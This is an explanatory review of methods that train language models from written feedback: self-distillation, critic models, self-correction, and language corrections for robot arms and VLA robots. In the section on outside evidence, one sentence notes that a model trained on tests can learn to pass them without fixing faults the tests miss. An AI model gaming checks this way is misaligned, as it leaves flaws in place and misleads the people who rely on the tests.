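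SDPO can also work without verbal feedback, by using the student's correct answers in place of comments on its failures. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across four science subjects and a tool-use task, with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. About nine tenths of that lead came from chemistry, where one model, Olmo3-7B-Instruct, reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, GRPO did better with both models.

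On average, SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, repeated the same calculation four times and got the answer wrong. The SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens.

A teacher can give useful corrections even when it can't solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and trained the model on one problem at a time, using the error messages from each failed attempt. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the messages in the prompt. On most of these problems, the teacher never succeeded when it wrote its own answer after a single round of feedback. It could still recognise some wrong steps, and the small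 corrections accumulated.

### When the blame lands on the wrong words

The teacher's predictions differ from the student's wherever the extra text changes them, even where the student made no mistake. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with either a reference solution or a larger model's critique as the extra text. The critique copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones.

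With the critique, the advantages were sharply negative around the mistake and positive on the correct steps. With the reference solution, they were negative almost everywhere, even in an entirely correct answer, because the reference phrased the same reasoning differently. The student was therefore learning to change its style as well as correct its errors.

The critique also led to higher accuracy, 35.8% compared with 30.6% for the reference solution and 19.7% for GRPO. But the test had only 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so the critique's lead over the reference solution amounts to 19 attempts out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best checkpoint on those same problems, so the pattern of advantages is better evidence than the accuracy figures.

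The critique had to repeat the correct steps. When it only noted "This step is correct", the advantages on that step became negative. A teacher tends to predict text that is already in its prompt, so repeating a correct step keeps training from discouraging it, but repeating a mistake does the same for the mistake. This fits the earlier result that adding the whole failed attempt made SDPO worse. People who comment on an answer rarely retype the parts they like, so training on their comments may discourage wording they approved of.

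Very large advantages can also distort training. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that log ratios are unbounded. For example, if a comment lowers a token's probability from 0.40 to 0.0001, the advantage is −8.3. OPSD therefore caps how much any single token can add to the loss.

SDPO can also fail to correct the choice that led to a mistake. Suppose a summary may have no more than 20 words, and the model uses 16 of them on the heating, which leaves no room for the landlord's agreement. The student and teacher may disagree only near the end, so SDPO corrects the last few words, although the mistake was to start with so much detail. A full gradient would also account for how early words affect which later situations arise, but SDPO and OPSD leave that part out. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this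 omission can produce a strictly worse policy even in a problem with only two steps.

Robert and Qader regard collapse, where a model can produce only a narrow range of answers, as the main failure of self-distillation. Because the teacher is a copy of the student, each can reinforce the other's tendencies. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) traces part of the problem to a bias towards common answers when the teacher learns from the model's own examples.

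Hübotter and colleagues also found that training eventually diverged when the teacher was always an exact copy of the current student, and accuracy never rose above 36.1%. A teacher fixed at its starting weights gave 48.8%. The best results, 49.3% and 50.6%, came from teachers that changed only slowly as the student learned.

### Attaching comments to passages

Unlike SDPO, *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly links each critique to the passages it concerns. It uses these pairs to train a reward model that writes a critique of a new answer and scores each passage. Reinforcement learning then uses the passage scores as rewards for the tokens in each passage. On summarisation, code generation and question answering, the paper reports better results than reinforcement learning from a single score per answer.

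For the rent summary, the pipeline might attach the comment to "wants to know if she can pay less rent" and score that phrase −1 and the rest 0. An engineer can read these scores and notice when a comment is attached to the wrong phrase, which is harder with thousands of log ratios. However, the method needs a second model, and an omission has no passage to mark. Most of the comments that Scheurer and colleagues collected were about missing information. SDPO handles omissions more naturally because the teacher can raise the probability of "landlord" at a position where the student wrote something else.

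### Learning from a second attempt

Rewriting methods such as ILF train on a second attempt written after the comment. They give the whole attempt a single weight, so they don't assign credit to individual tokens. But the model learns from a complete text whose parts fit together, which avoids SDPO's difficulty with early choices.

The self-distillation method in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* works this way. It measures second attempts against the average of the first ones because comparing second attempts with one another, as GRPO normally would, could remove the signal when the comments are good. If 95% of second attempts succeed, all eight in a group succeed about 66% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups even if its first attempts were still failing.

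*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (May 2026) extends the approach to tasks with no correct answer. Its method, DITTO, trains a model to imitate people in ten tasks, such as negotiating a price or writing the way a particular user writes. For each prompt, the model writes eight drafts, a judge model comments on each, and the model uses the comments to write a second version of each draft. GRPO then ranks all 16 answers. If the drafts average 0.4 and the second versions 0.7, the group average is 0.55, so training favours the second versions and discourages the drafts. A further GRPO step trains the model to make better use of comments, which kept the second versions ahead of the drafts as training went on.

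DITTO averaged 0.726 across the ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained model, and it beat GRPO on eight of them. The researchers sampled only 100 test items per task, so small differences on single tasks are unreliable. The judge that wrote the comments, GPT-5-nano, scored only 0.469 on the tasks itself, so DITTO was probably not just copying a stronger model.

The same paper tested SDPO on one of these tasks, a simulation of social encounters in which characters pursue private goals. SDPO's scores collapsed on most measures, though not on secret-keeping. Adding GRPO helped, but the combination still did worse than DITTO. A comment such as "you were too dismissive" applies to the whole conversation and would call for a different approach from the start, so token-by-token correction may be a poor fit. But the experiment covers only one task and doesn't show why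 SDPO did poorly.

### Saving comments for the hardest problems

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a comment only when all eight attempts at a problem fail, because if some succeed, the model can learn from the scores which answers to favour. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarises what went wrong across the eight attempts, and the model being trained tries again, up to twice, with the summary in its context.

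If some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the failures. If all of them succeed, GRPO has no failures to compare them with, so a separate loss trains the model to prefer each new answer to one of the earlier failures. If all of them fail, the model doesn't train on that problem. A comment can influence training only if it leads to an answer that passes a program's check.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics and science benchmarks, without comments at test time. GPT-4o wrote the comments for every method that used them.

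| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| SDPO | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| GRPO plus predicting the comment | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

SDPO no longer outperforms GRPO here. The comments concern mathematical reasoning and come from another model, not from running code as in the tests by Hübotter and colleagues. Li and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, which usually favours the new method. Even so, the result suggests that SDPO's advantage depends on the kind of feedback.

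MulFeRL's success is somewhat puzzling because it trains the model on successful second attempts with the comment still in context. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, rewarding second attempts in this way barely improved the first ones. One possible reason for the difference is that MulFeRL puts the comment in a fixed slot inside the model's own reasoning and leaves that slot empty at test time, which makes training and testing more alike. Replacing the slot with an ordinary prompt lowered accuracy on a competition benchmark from 24.0% to 20.7%, but most of the method's gain came from the second attempts. The extra attempts also mean that training takes more compute than GRPO.

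*I-SDPO* (2026) follows the same principle with token-level training. It uses self-distillation when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO otherwise. As the model improves, fewer groups fail completely, so the method relies less on the teacher. On materials science and physics questions, it used GRPO for about 90 to 96% of the training data and was still more accurate than a related method that relied on the teacher more often.

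### A case where feedback added nothing

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, used SDPO to tune a 120-billion-parameter model on five tasks in writing GPU kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors. The score was the share of kernels that were correct and faster than a reference version. One version of the method gave the teacher the results of running each kernel, including compiler errors, correctness and speed. The other left this feedback out.

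Over three runs, the model averaged 26.3% with feedback (standard deviation 8.6 points) and 30.4% without it (standard deviation 7.6 points). The ranges overlap widely, mostly because some runs were harder than others, but within each run the model did 3 to 5 points worse with feedback. Three runs on five tasks are too few to conclude that feedback hurt performance, but there is no sign that it helped.

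Barnes attributes the result to reward density. A speed measurement is a continuous number, so it already distinguishes a slightly better kernel from a slightly worse one, and a description of the outcome adds little. This agrees with the theory that feedback helps only to the extent that it carries information the score lacks. Barnes suggests testing the idea by reducing the speed measurement to pass or fail, but has not done so.

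The explanation doesn't fit the experiment perfectly. In Barnes's description, SDPO's token-level signal replaced the score, so the model wasn't getting the dense reward directly. The feedback may instead have been uninformative. The model's kernels were already correct 98.4% of the time at the end of its earlier training, so most reports probably contained a speed and no error. Such a report gives the same information as a score and doesn't explain why a kernel is slow.

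Neither version taught the model much. In the one run for which Barnes gives all three figures, it scored 37.5% before tuning, 38.8% after tuning without feedback and 35.6% after tuning with it. Because the method barely works here, we can't learn much from the experiment about which part of it matters. Barnes also suggests that a model this large may already have learned what an error message would teach it.

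### The model has to understand the comment already

All the self-distillation methods assume that the model does better after reading the comment. SDPO assumes that the comment shifts the model's predictions at the right words, and the second-attempt methods assume that the model can use the comment to write a better answer. These methods teach the model to do without a comment what it can already do with one in its prompt, but they don't improve its understanding of feedback.

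Results for models of different sizes support this. SDPO did slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and its lead grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues then combined the two kinds of advantage, weighting the one from the score at 0.9 and the one from the teacher at 0.1. This improved the 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably but made the 8-billion-parameter one slightly worse.

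Even a capable model may need help interpreting raw feedback. An error message shows that a program failed, but often not which decision caused the failure. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), SDPO got worse when the model made only one attempt per question, because there were no successful attempts to show the teacher. Performance recovered, and exceeded that of SDPO with eight attempts, when the model first explained what had gone wrong and kept a running set of lessons.

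The quality of the comments matters too. Li and colleagues repeated their Qwen3-4B experiment with weaker models writing the comments. SDPO fell from 61.5% with GPT-4o's comments to 60.1% with comments from an untrained copy of the model, and to 57.9% with comments from a model less than half its size. GRPO, which uses no comments, scored 61.2%, so SDPO matched it only with GPT-4o's comments. MulFeRL scored 65.6% with comments from the untrained copy and 61.3% with those from the smaller model. Its checks on the final answer probably limited the harm from weak comments, because a comment that doesn't lead to a correct second attempt has no effect.

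Token-level methods have no such check. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO may fail when feedback is uninformative or misleading, and they leave tasks without verifiable answers to future work. Those tasks include summarizing a forum post and most of the chats whose follow-up messages other researchers have begun to use as feedback. If the comment in the rent example had wrongly claimed that the landlord had refused, the teacher would have raised the probability of "refused" just as it raised that of "landlord".

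Robert and Qader also warn that even a random training signal can raise the benchmark scores of Qwen models, though researchers haven't found this effect in Llama or OLMo models. Most of the results above come from Qwen models, so the Olmo results in science and tool use are valuable, but the feedback there consisted of the model's own correct answers, not comments. To find out how much a comment contributes, Robert and Qader recommend comparing it with an empty or random one and giving each method the same amount of computation. SDPO needs less generated text, but that doesn't translate directly into less computation. They cite a measurement in which one training step on Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 seconds with GRPO.

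## Comments written by models

In most of the recent experiments on feedback-conditioned training and self-distillation, a language model wrote the comments, mainly because human comments cost more. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid experienced contractors to review code, and a typical review took about 50 minutes. At that rate, reviewing 50,000 answers would take about 42,000 hours.

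A critic model works from the post, the summary and what it learned in training, so its comments can't contain everything a person's can. It can point out that the rent summary omits the landlord's agreement, which is in the post, but not that the tenant has already seen a lawyer and only wants two lines to send to the letting agent. A single critic also repeats its mistakes throughout a dataset, while the mistakes of many annotators partly cancel out. Xu and colleagues' theory allows for random errors in feedback but not for consistent ones.

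### Constitutional AI's critiques and revisions

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human labels of harmful replies with 16 written principles, each made up of a request for a critique and a request for a revision.

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. When the user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app.
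2. A program draws a principle at random and adds its critique request, which might ask what is harmful, unethical or illegal about the reply. The model writes that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The program adds the revision request, and the model rewrites its reply. It now advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
4. The revision takes the place of the original reply. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until it has four revisions.
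5. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts paired with the revisions from every round. They mix in answers to ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

The procedure used 182,831 provocative prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model, and produced about 731,000 revisions, or about four per prompt. As in ILF, the critiques are discarded before fine-tuning. ILF selects the best refinement, whereas this procedure trains on every revision.

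The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later ones kept raising the harmlessness score but lowered the helpfulness score. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only model that wrote the replies, but more harmful than a model trained on human comparison labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A second stage, which did not use the critiques, brought larger gains. A model chose the better reply in each pair according to the principles, and reinforcement learning used its choices.

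Bai and colleagues also asked for revisions without a critique. Critiques improved small models' scores but made little difference to large models' scores. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. The instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough for a large model. Similarly, almost half the gain in Scheurer and colleagues' summaries came from just asking for a rewrite. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

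### Training a critic

The model that wrote these critiques was not specially trained for the task, but its prompt included a few examples. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned OpenAI models to imitate human annotators' critiques of summaries, without using a reward.

Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. Labelers who saw up to eight model critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw in it, assisted labelers found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The critiques didn't seem to make labelers accept false complaints, because the writers judged 71% of assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of unassisted labelers' criticisms. Human critiques were still substantially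 more helpful than the model's.

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected free training data from online forums, treating a post as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique. They kept replies that readers had voted for and that showed signs of being real criticism, such as the answerer later editing the answer. After adding 1,317 critiques from paid experts, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters, again without a reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, its critiques won 53% to 87% of comparisons on average, depending on the competing model. Human judges rated it about level with ChatGPT.

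Imitation teaches a critic to write like a human reviewer, whether or not the criticism leads to a better answer. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, rewarded their critic for the result instead. A small critic commented on GPT-3's answer, GPT-3 revised it, and the critic's reward was the similarity between the revision and a reference answer. One task was to put words in alphabetical order, with the reward

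1 − (number of word edits needed to reach the correct list) / (length of the longer list)

If the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and GPT-3's revision leaves out "mug", the revision is one edit away from the four-word list, so the critic receives 0.75.

| Comment on GPT-3's list | Lists exactly right |
|---|---|
| No comment, original list | 63.7% |
| Critic trained by imitation only | 38.9% |
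| "Improve the answer." every time | 65.9% |
| Critic trained on the reward | 66.1% |
| Correct comment | 75.9% |

The imitation critic had learned from artificial mistakes that GPT-3 rarely made, and its comments misled GPT-3. Reinforcement learning fixed this, but the trained critic beat the fixed instruction by only 0.2 points, or two lists in a test set of 1,000. Its advantage was clearer over several rounds, where it led to up to seven further corrections, while GPT-3 under the fixed instruction did not improve and occasionally scrambled a list that was already right.

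McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained the critic model CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques. Rating a critique is difficult if nobody knows what is wrong with the answer, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rating, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on the reward model. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, possibly because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to check for.

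Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, but CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also invents more. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer bugs. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better critiques would lead to better training data and a better model, but testing this directly would have been too expensive.

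CriticGPT also criticised ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it raised a problem, reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer marked down 6% of these answers. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it raised a problem.

Tayal and colleagues conclude that dedicated critics consistently outperform models that criticise their own work, but the near-tie in the alphabetical task is a reason for caution. General models have also become good enough that many researchers, including Luo and colleagues and Li and colleagues, no longer train a critic.

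### Learning to solve problems by writing critiques

A model can also get better at a task by learning to criticise answers to it. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, collected 50,000 questions with answers of mixed quality and had GPT-4o write a detailed critique of each answer. They trained models to produce critique c from question x and answer y by maximising log P(c | x, y), without using a reward. In tests, the models answered new questions, so the results measure problem-solving rather than the quality of critiques.

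Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, this method beat the best ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 to 10.4 points on three 7-billion-parameter base models. The strongest model rose from 37.8% to 57.1%, while fine-tuning it on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions gave 50.4%. A version with shorter critiques still scored 55.2%, so the fact that GPT-4o's critiques are longer than its answers does not seem to explain all of the difference. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%.

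Luo and colleagues' model, by contrast, got much worse at mathematics when it learned to write GPT-5-nano's short comments. The most likely explanation is that a detailed critique of a mathematics answer works through the problem, so a model that learns to write one also practises the reasoning. A model learns very little mathematics from writing a comment such as "clear but incomplete".

### Marking behaviour worth imitating

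Critics can also judge actions in an environment. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's comments to train a small critic, which then guided an agent without further calls to GPT-4.

The agent first learns to copy demonstrations and then attempts some tasks, while a program describes its surroundings in text. GPT-4 reads 20 steps at a time and lists the ones that helped. For example, if the task is to put a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge, taking the lettuce to the sink helps but cooking it doesn't. A model with 770 million parameters is trained to predict whether GPT-4 would list a step as helpful. This smaller model then labels new steps as the agent works, and the agent trains on the demonstrations and the steps labeled helpful.

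The researchers tested the method in a text version of a simulated kitchen (ALFWorld), a text simulation of science experiments (ScienceWorld) and Street View images that the agent navigates by following written directions (Touchdown). None of the tests used a physical robot. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
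| Plus actions that GPT-4 suggested | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Plus the agent's own steps that the critic marked | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| Plus one round of marked practice in the test environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |

GPT-4's comments were more useful than its suggestions, even though it wrote the same amount of text for both. In ScienceWorld, an agent has to choose from a very large number of possible actions, but judging one action is no harder when there are more alternatives. The largest gains came from practice in the test environments, where the agent had the small critic's judgments but no new demonstrations.

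The critic agreed with GPT-4's verdicts much more in ALFWorld than in Touchdown, with F1 scores of 93.2 and 43.9 out of 100, so GPT-4's knowledge may explain little of the improvement in Touchdown. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that explains each verdict, and its agreement with GPT-4 was almost the same. A person can use the explanations to check the critic, but the agent still learns only from which steps the critic approved.

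### The shared blind spot

A model's criticism of its own work helps least with the mistakes that most need correcting, because the model will probably repeat the misreading that caused them. For example, if it misreads a forum post and believes a landlord promised to restore the heating, it will probably approve a summary that includes the false promise.

Self-criticism can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability a, and a round of self-correction fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

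a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model starts with 70% accuracy (a = 0.70), and revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers (f = 0.20) but spoils 10% of its right ones (b = 0.10). Accuracy then falls to 69%. If the model starts at 90% and f and b stay the same, accuracy falls to 83%, because a better model has more right answers to spoil.

McAleese and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) for the observation that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model gets extra information than when it relies on itself. Tayal and colleagues attribute failures of self-correction to blind spots that the critic and the answering model share, and add that the problem is worse in smaller models. They also report that models that criticise one another can agree on the same mistake if they share biases, and that such debates don't consistently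 beat simpler single-model methods.

A model may also recognise that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell whether a summary had a flaw with how well they could describe one. Larger models were better at both, but the gap between the two abilities did not clearly shrink.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, haven't clearly overcome the difficulty of finding their own mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained very little from revising its answers unaided. Much stronger models have come out since, so this result may not apply to the newest ones.

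Training can reduce the problem. In the strongest result from 2026, Klissarov and colleagues trained a model to predict a teacher's hints, and it became good at criticising its own attempts. That ability still came from outside evidence, because the teacher could see the solution.

### When outside evidence helps

A test result avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. If a program checks every answer, the model can leave the correct ones alone, so b falls to zero. With the same invented numbers, accuracy rises from 70% to 76% instead of falling to 69%. An error message may also raise f by showing the model where to look.

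Tayal and colleagues point out that a model can receive an accurate test report and still misidentify the cause of the failure. A model that trains on tests can also learn to pass them without fixing faults they don't check for.

No program can reliably judge summaries, conversations or most advice, but a checklist can be used instead, as in Lee and colleagues' study. If one item is "mentions that the landlord agreed to lower the rent", even a fairly weak model can check the summary against it. Somebody has to know that the agreement matters to put it on the list, and for the forum post that was the reader who complained.

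## Correcting a robot while it moves

A person watching a robot arm can notice a mistake that the robot's model has failed to detect. If the arm is heading for a glass, a few words may be enough to prevent an accident. Several research groups have built systems that change a robot's current motion in response to such corrections. These systems don't update the robot's weights or stored knowledge, so the operator has to give the same correction again next time.

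Even a simple correction can be hard to interpret. Suppose an operator faces a robot across a table and says "a bit to the left" as its arm carries a cup past a bottle. The operator's left is the robot's right. The phrase could mean left of the arm's current position or left of the bottle, and "a bit" could be one centimetre or ten. Timing matters too, because an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 30 centimetres in the second and a half the operator takes to notice a problem and speak.

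*ExTraCT*, a paper on correcting robot arms through language, defines the task as finding the most likely corrected trajectory:

ξ* = argmax P(ξ | E, l, ξ₀)

Here ξ₀ is the original trajectory, l is the correction, and E lists the name and position of each object. The formula omits where the speaker is standing and when they spoke, so a system built on it has to make assumptions about both.

### Turning words into costs

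An early approach, described in *Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators* (Broad, Arkin and colleagues, 2017), gave the robot a fixed set of meanings and used a parser to match each phrase to one of them. A motion planner, a program that searches for a path, then found movements that fitted the meaning. The method needed little data and worked while the arm was moving. However, Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, call the hand-designed meanings brittle and point out that the planner needed full knowledge of how the environment behaves.

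Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, replaced the fixed meanings with a neural network. Their planner chooses the movement with the lowest total cost, and a correction adds a term to that total:

total cost = cost of the task + cost of collisions and joint limits + cost from the correction

The network receives an image of the scene, the arm's position and the correction. It outputs a map with a cost for every position, and a mask that selects the positions where the map applies. Suppose a direct route past a glass has a cost of 10 and a detour has a cost of 14, so the planner takes the direct route. If the correction "stay away from the glass" adds 9 to the direct route and 1 to the detour, the totals become 19 and 15, and the planner switches to the detour.

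Corrections such as "go slower" or "stay away from the glass" remain in force as constraints. "Go to the left of the bottle" instead sets a temporary goal, which replaces the original goal until the arm reaches it. This helps when the arm is stuck behind an obstacle. The planner moves the arm to reduce the straight-line distance to its goal, so the arm can get stuck if every way around the obstacle first leads further from the goal.

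The planner failed on 6.4% of the simulated problems. One correction fixed 81% of these failures and two fixed 93%, which raised the overall success rate from 94% to 99%. When the planner received the goal only in words, without its coordinates, it succeeded 65% of the time. The network was therefore much better at helping a planner that already had a goal than at specifying the goal from words.

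### Redrawing the path

A network can also change the path directly. *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) represents a path as 100 points on a flat map. Its network takes these points, the objects' names and positions, and the command, and outputs the new path one point at a time, much as a language model outputs tokens. To work out which object the user means, it compares the command with the objects' names using CLIP, a pretrained model that represents text and images in a common form.

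The researchers trained the network on 10,000 synthetic examples. One planner generated each original path, and another generated the corrected version after a program changed its cost weights. The commands included "a bit", "much" and "very", so the network learned to move the path by different amounts. The researchers' settings determined how far "a bit" moved the path, since nobody had measured what people mean by the phrase.

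Bucker and colleagues then tested the system on a real robot arm that carried a bottle of wine dangerously close to a tower of crystal glasses. They interviewed ten people, who tried to make the path safer in four ways.

| Way of changing the path | Average attempts | Success rate | Average time | Predictability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a command in words | 1.33 | 100% | 81 s | 72 |
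| Drawing a new path | 1.89 | 64.7% | 120 s | 88 |
| Guiding the arm by hand | 1.78 | 56.2% | 139 s | 96 |
| Setting the planner's weights by keyboard | 4.00 | 91.7% | 284 s | 48 |

Many of the drawn and hand-guided paths failed because the arm's joints couldn't follow them. Commands were the fastest and most reliable method, but users found the resulting path less predictable than one they had drawn or demonstrated. The study also suited the system, because users only had to keep the bottle away from one object, a kind of change the network had been trained on, and markers gave it the exact position of everything on the table.

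### Changing what the joystick does

Cui and colleagues let the user keep partial control of the robot. People with limited mobility may steer a robot arm with a joystick that has only two axes, although the arm's hand can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. Conventional controls assign the joystick to two of these movements at a time, so users have to keep switching between pairs. An earlier system, LILA, learned from demonstrations what each joystick axis should do for a given task. For "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pressing down moves the hand towards the book.

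LILA keeps the same joystick mapping throughout the task, so a user can get stuck if the book reaches the shelf at a slight angle. Cui and colleagues' LILAC lets the user say "tilt down a little bit", and pressing left on the joystick then adjusts the hand's angle. LILAC works in five steps.

1. A small network encodes the robot's joint angles, the position and angle of its hand, and the positions of the objects.
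2. The system takes the user's latest utterance, finds the most similar one in its training data, and encodes that. The user presses a button once the correction has done its job, and the system returns to the previous instruction.
3. GPT-3 judges whether the utterance depends on the surroundings. It outputs α = 1 for "towards the blue marker" and α = 0 for "tilt down a little bit".
4. The system computes α × (encoded state) + (1 − α) × (a learned constant), so an utterance with α = 0 ignores the objects. The encoded utterance then scales and shifts the result.
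5. A final network turns this into a table B with six rows, one for each movement of the hand, and two columns, one for each joystick axis. The robot's action is a = B × z, where z is the position of the joystick.

Suppose the first column of B is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0). The first three numbers are movements forward, sideways and up, and the last three are rotations. Pushing the joystick halfway along its first axis gives (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0), which moves the book forward and up. After "tilt down a little bit", the column might become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the same push would only tilt the book. When the joystick is centred, z and the action are both zero, so the arm stays still while the user speaks. The user decides how much "a little bit" is by how long they push.

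The researchers guided the arm by hand, so the demonstrations contain no joystick movements. During training, an extra network therefore compresses each six-number action into two numbers, and B reconstructs the action from them. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, and the researchers discard the extra network afterwards. LILAC has only 188,000 parameters and trains on a laptop.

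It needed 50 demonstrations of complete tasks, plus a set of corrections that the researchers recorded in less than two hours. They replayed the demonstrations, stopped at random points and demonstrated a correction from there. Using GPT-3 in step 3 kept this set small, because a single example of "to the left" can then apply wherever the arm is.

Twelve university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before, tested LILAC against LILA and an imitation model that carried out the instruction without help. All three methods were trained on the same data. The five tasks included opening a drawer by its small knob and sliding a book into a gap with a few millimetres to spare. Each student tried three of the tasks twice with every method, which makes 72 attempts per method.

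LILAC had the highest success rate at reaching the object, grasping it, moving it and completing the task. Its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant (p < 0.05) at every stage except reaching. Students also rated it significantly better on six of seven survey questions, including ease of use and willingness to use it again.

The comparison with LILA is more informative, since LILAC differed from it mainly in letting users make corrections. The imitation model was at a disadvantage because such models usually need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Some students used corrections more than the researchers intended. They abandoned the movements that LILAC had learned for the task and steered the hand one axis at a time, which would be slow in a longer task.

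### Robots that take spoken interjections

By 2025, researchers were building similar abilities into robots that work without a joystick. These robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A VLA model can usually follow a simple command such as "pick up the cup", but not a remark such as "that's not trash".

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. The high-level model receives the camera images and everything the user has asked for, and writes a short command. The low-level model, a vision-language-action model called π₀, turns the command into movements. The high-level model writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks. If the user says "that's not trash" while the robot is holding a bowl, the high-level model can identify the bowl in the camera images and write a command to put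 it down. *Yell At Your Robot*, a 2024 system that also learned from corrections, used a similar division, but Shi and colleagues wanted to handle a wider range of remarks.

Few recordings exist of people interrupting robots, so the researchers generated the remarks. They divided recordings of human-operated robots into steps of one to three seconds, such as "pick up KitKat". They gave each step and its images to a large vision-language model, which generated something a user might have said to prompt that step, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" They then trained the high-level model to produce the step from the images and the generated remark.

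The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command matched the user's wishes and the scene. Hi Robot's commands were over 40% more accurate than those of GPT-4o in the same role. GPT-4o sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while its gripper was full, and once told it to "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4o wasn't trained on the robot's data, so the result shows the value of that training more than any weakness in large models.

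In Hi Robot's other comparisons, the VLA model without a high-level model didn't react to remarks made during the task, and training it on the invented remarks only partly fixed this. The two-model system ignored corrections such as "this is not trash" if it was trained without the invented remarks. When a human expert wrote the commands, the low-level model carried them out almost perfectly, so most of the remaining failures came from the high-level model choosing the wrong command.

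*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets people interrupt a robot that is already moving. It runs two copies of the same model on a humanoid robot. One copy controls the current action while the other listens and can answer a question, stop the action or take over with a new one. To teach the model to stop, the researchers inserted remarks such as "Stop!" at random points in recorded movements and paired them with a marker that halts the robot. The retrained model always responded correctly to such requests, while the original never did.

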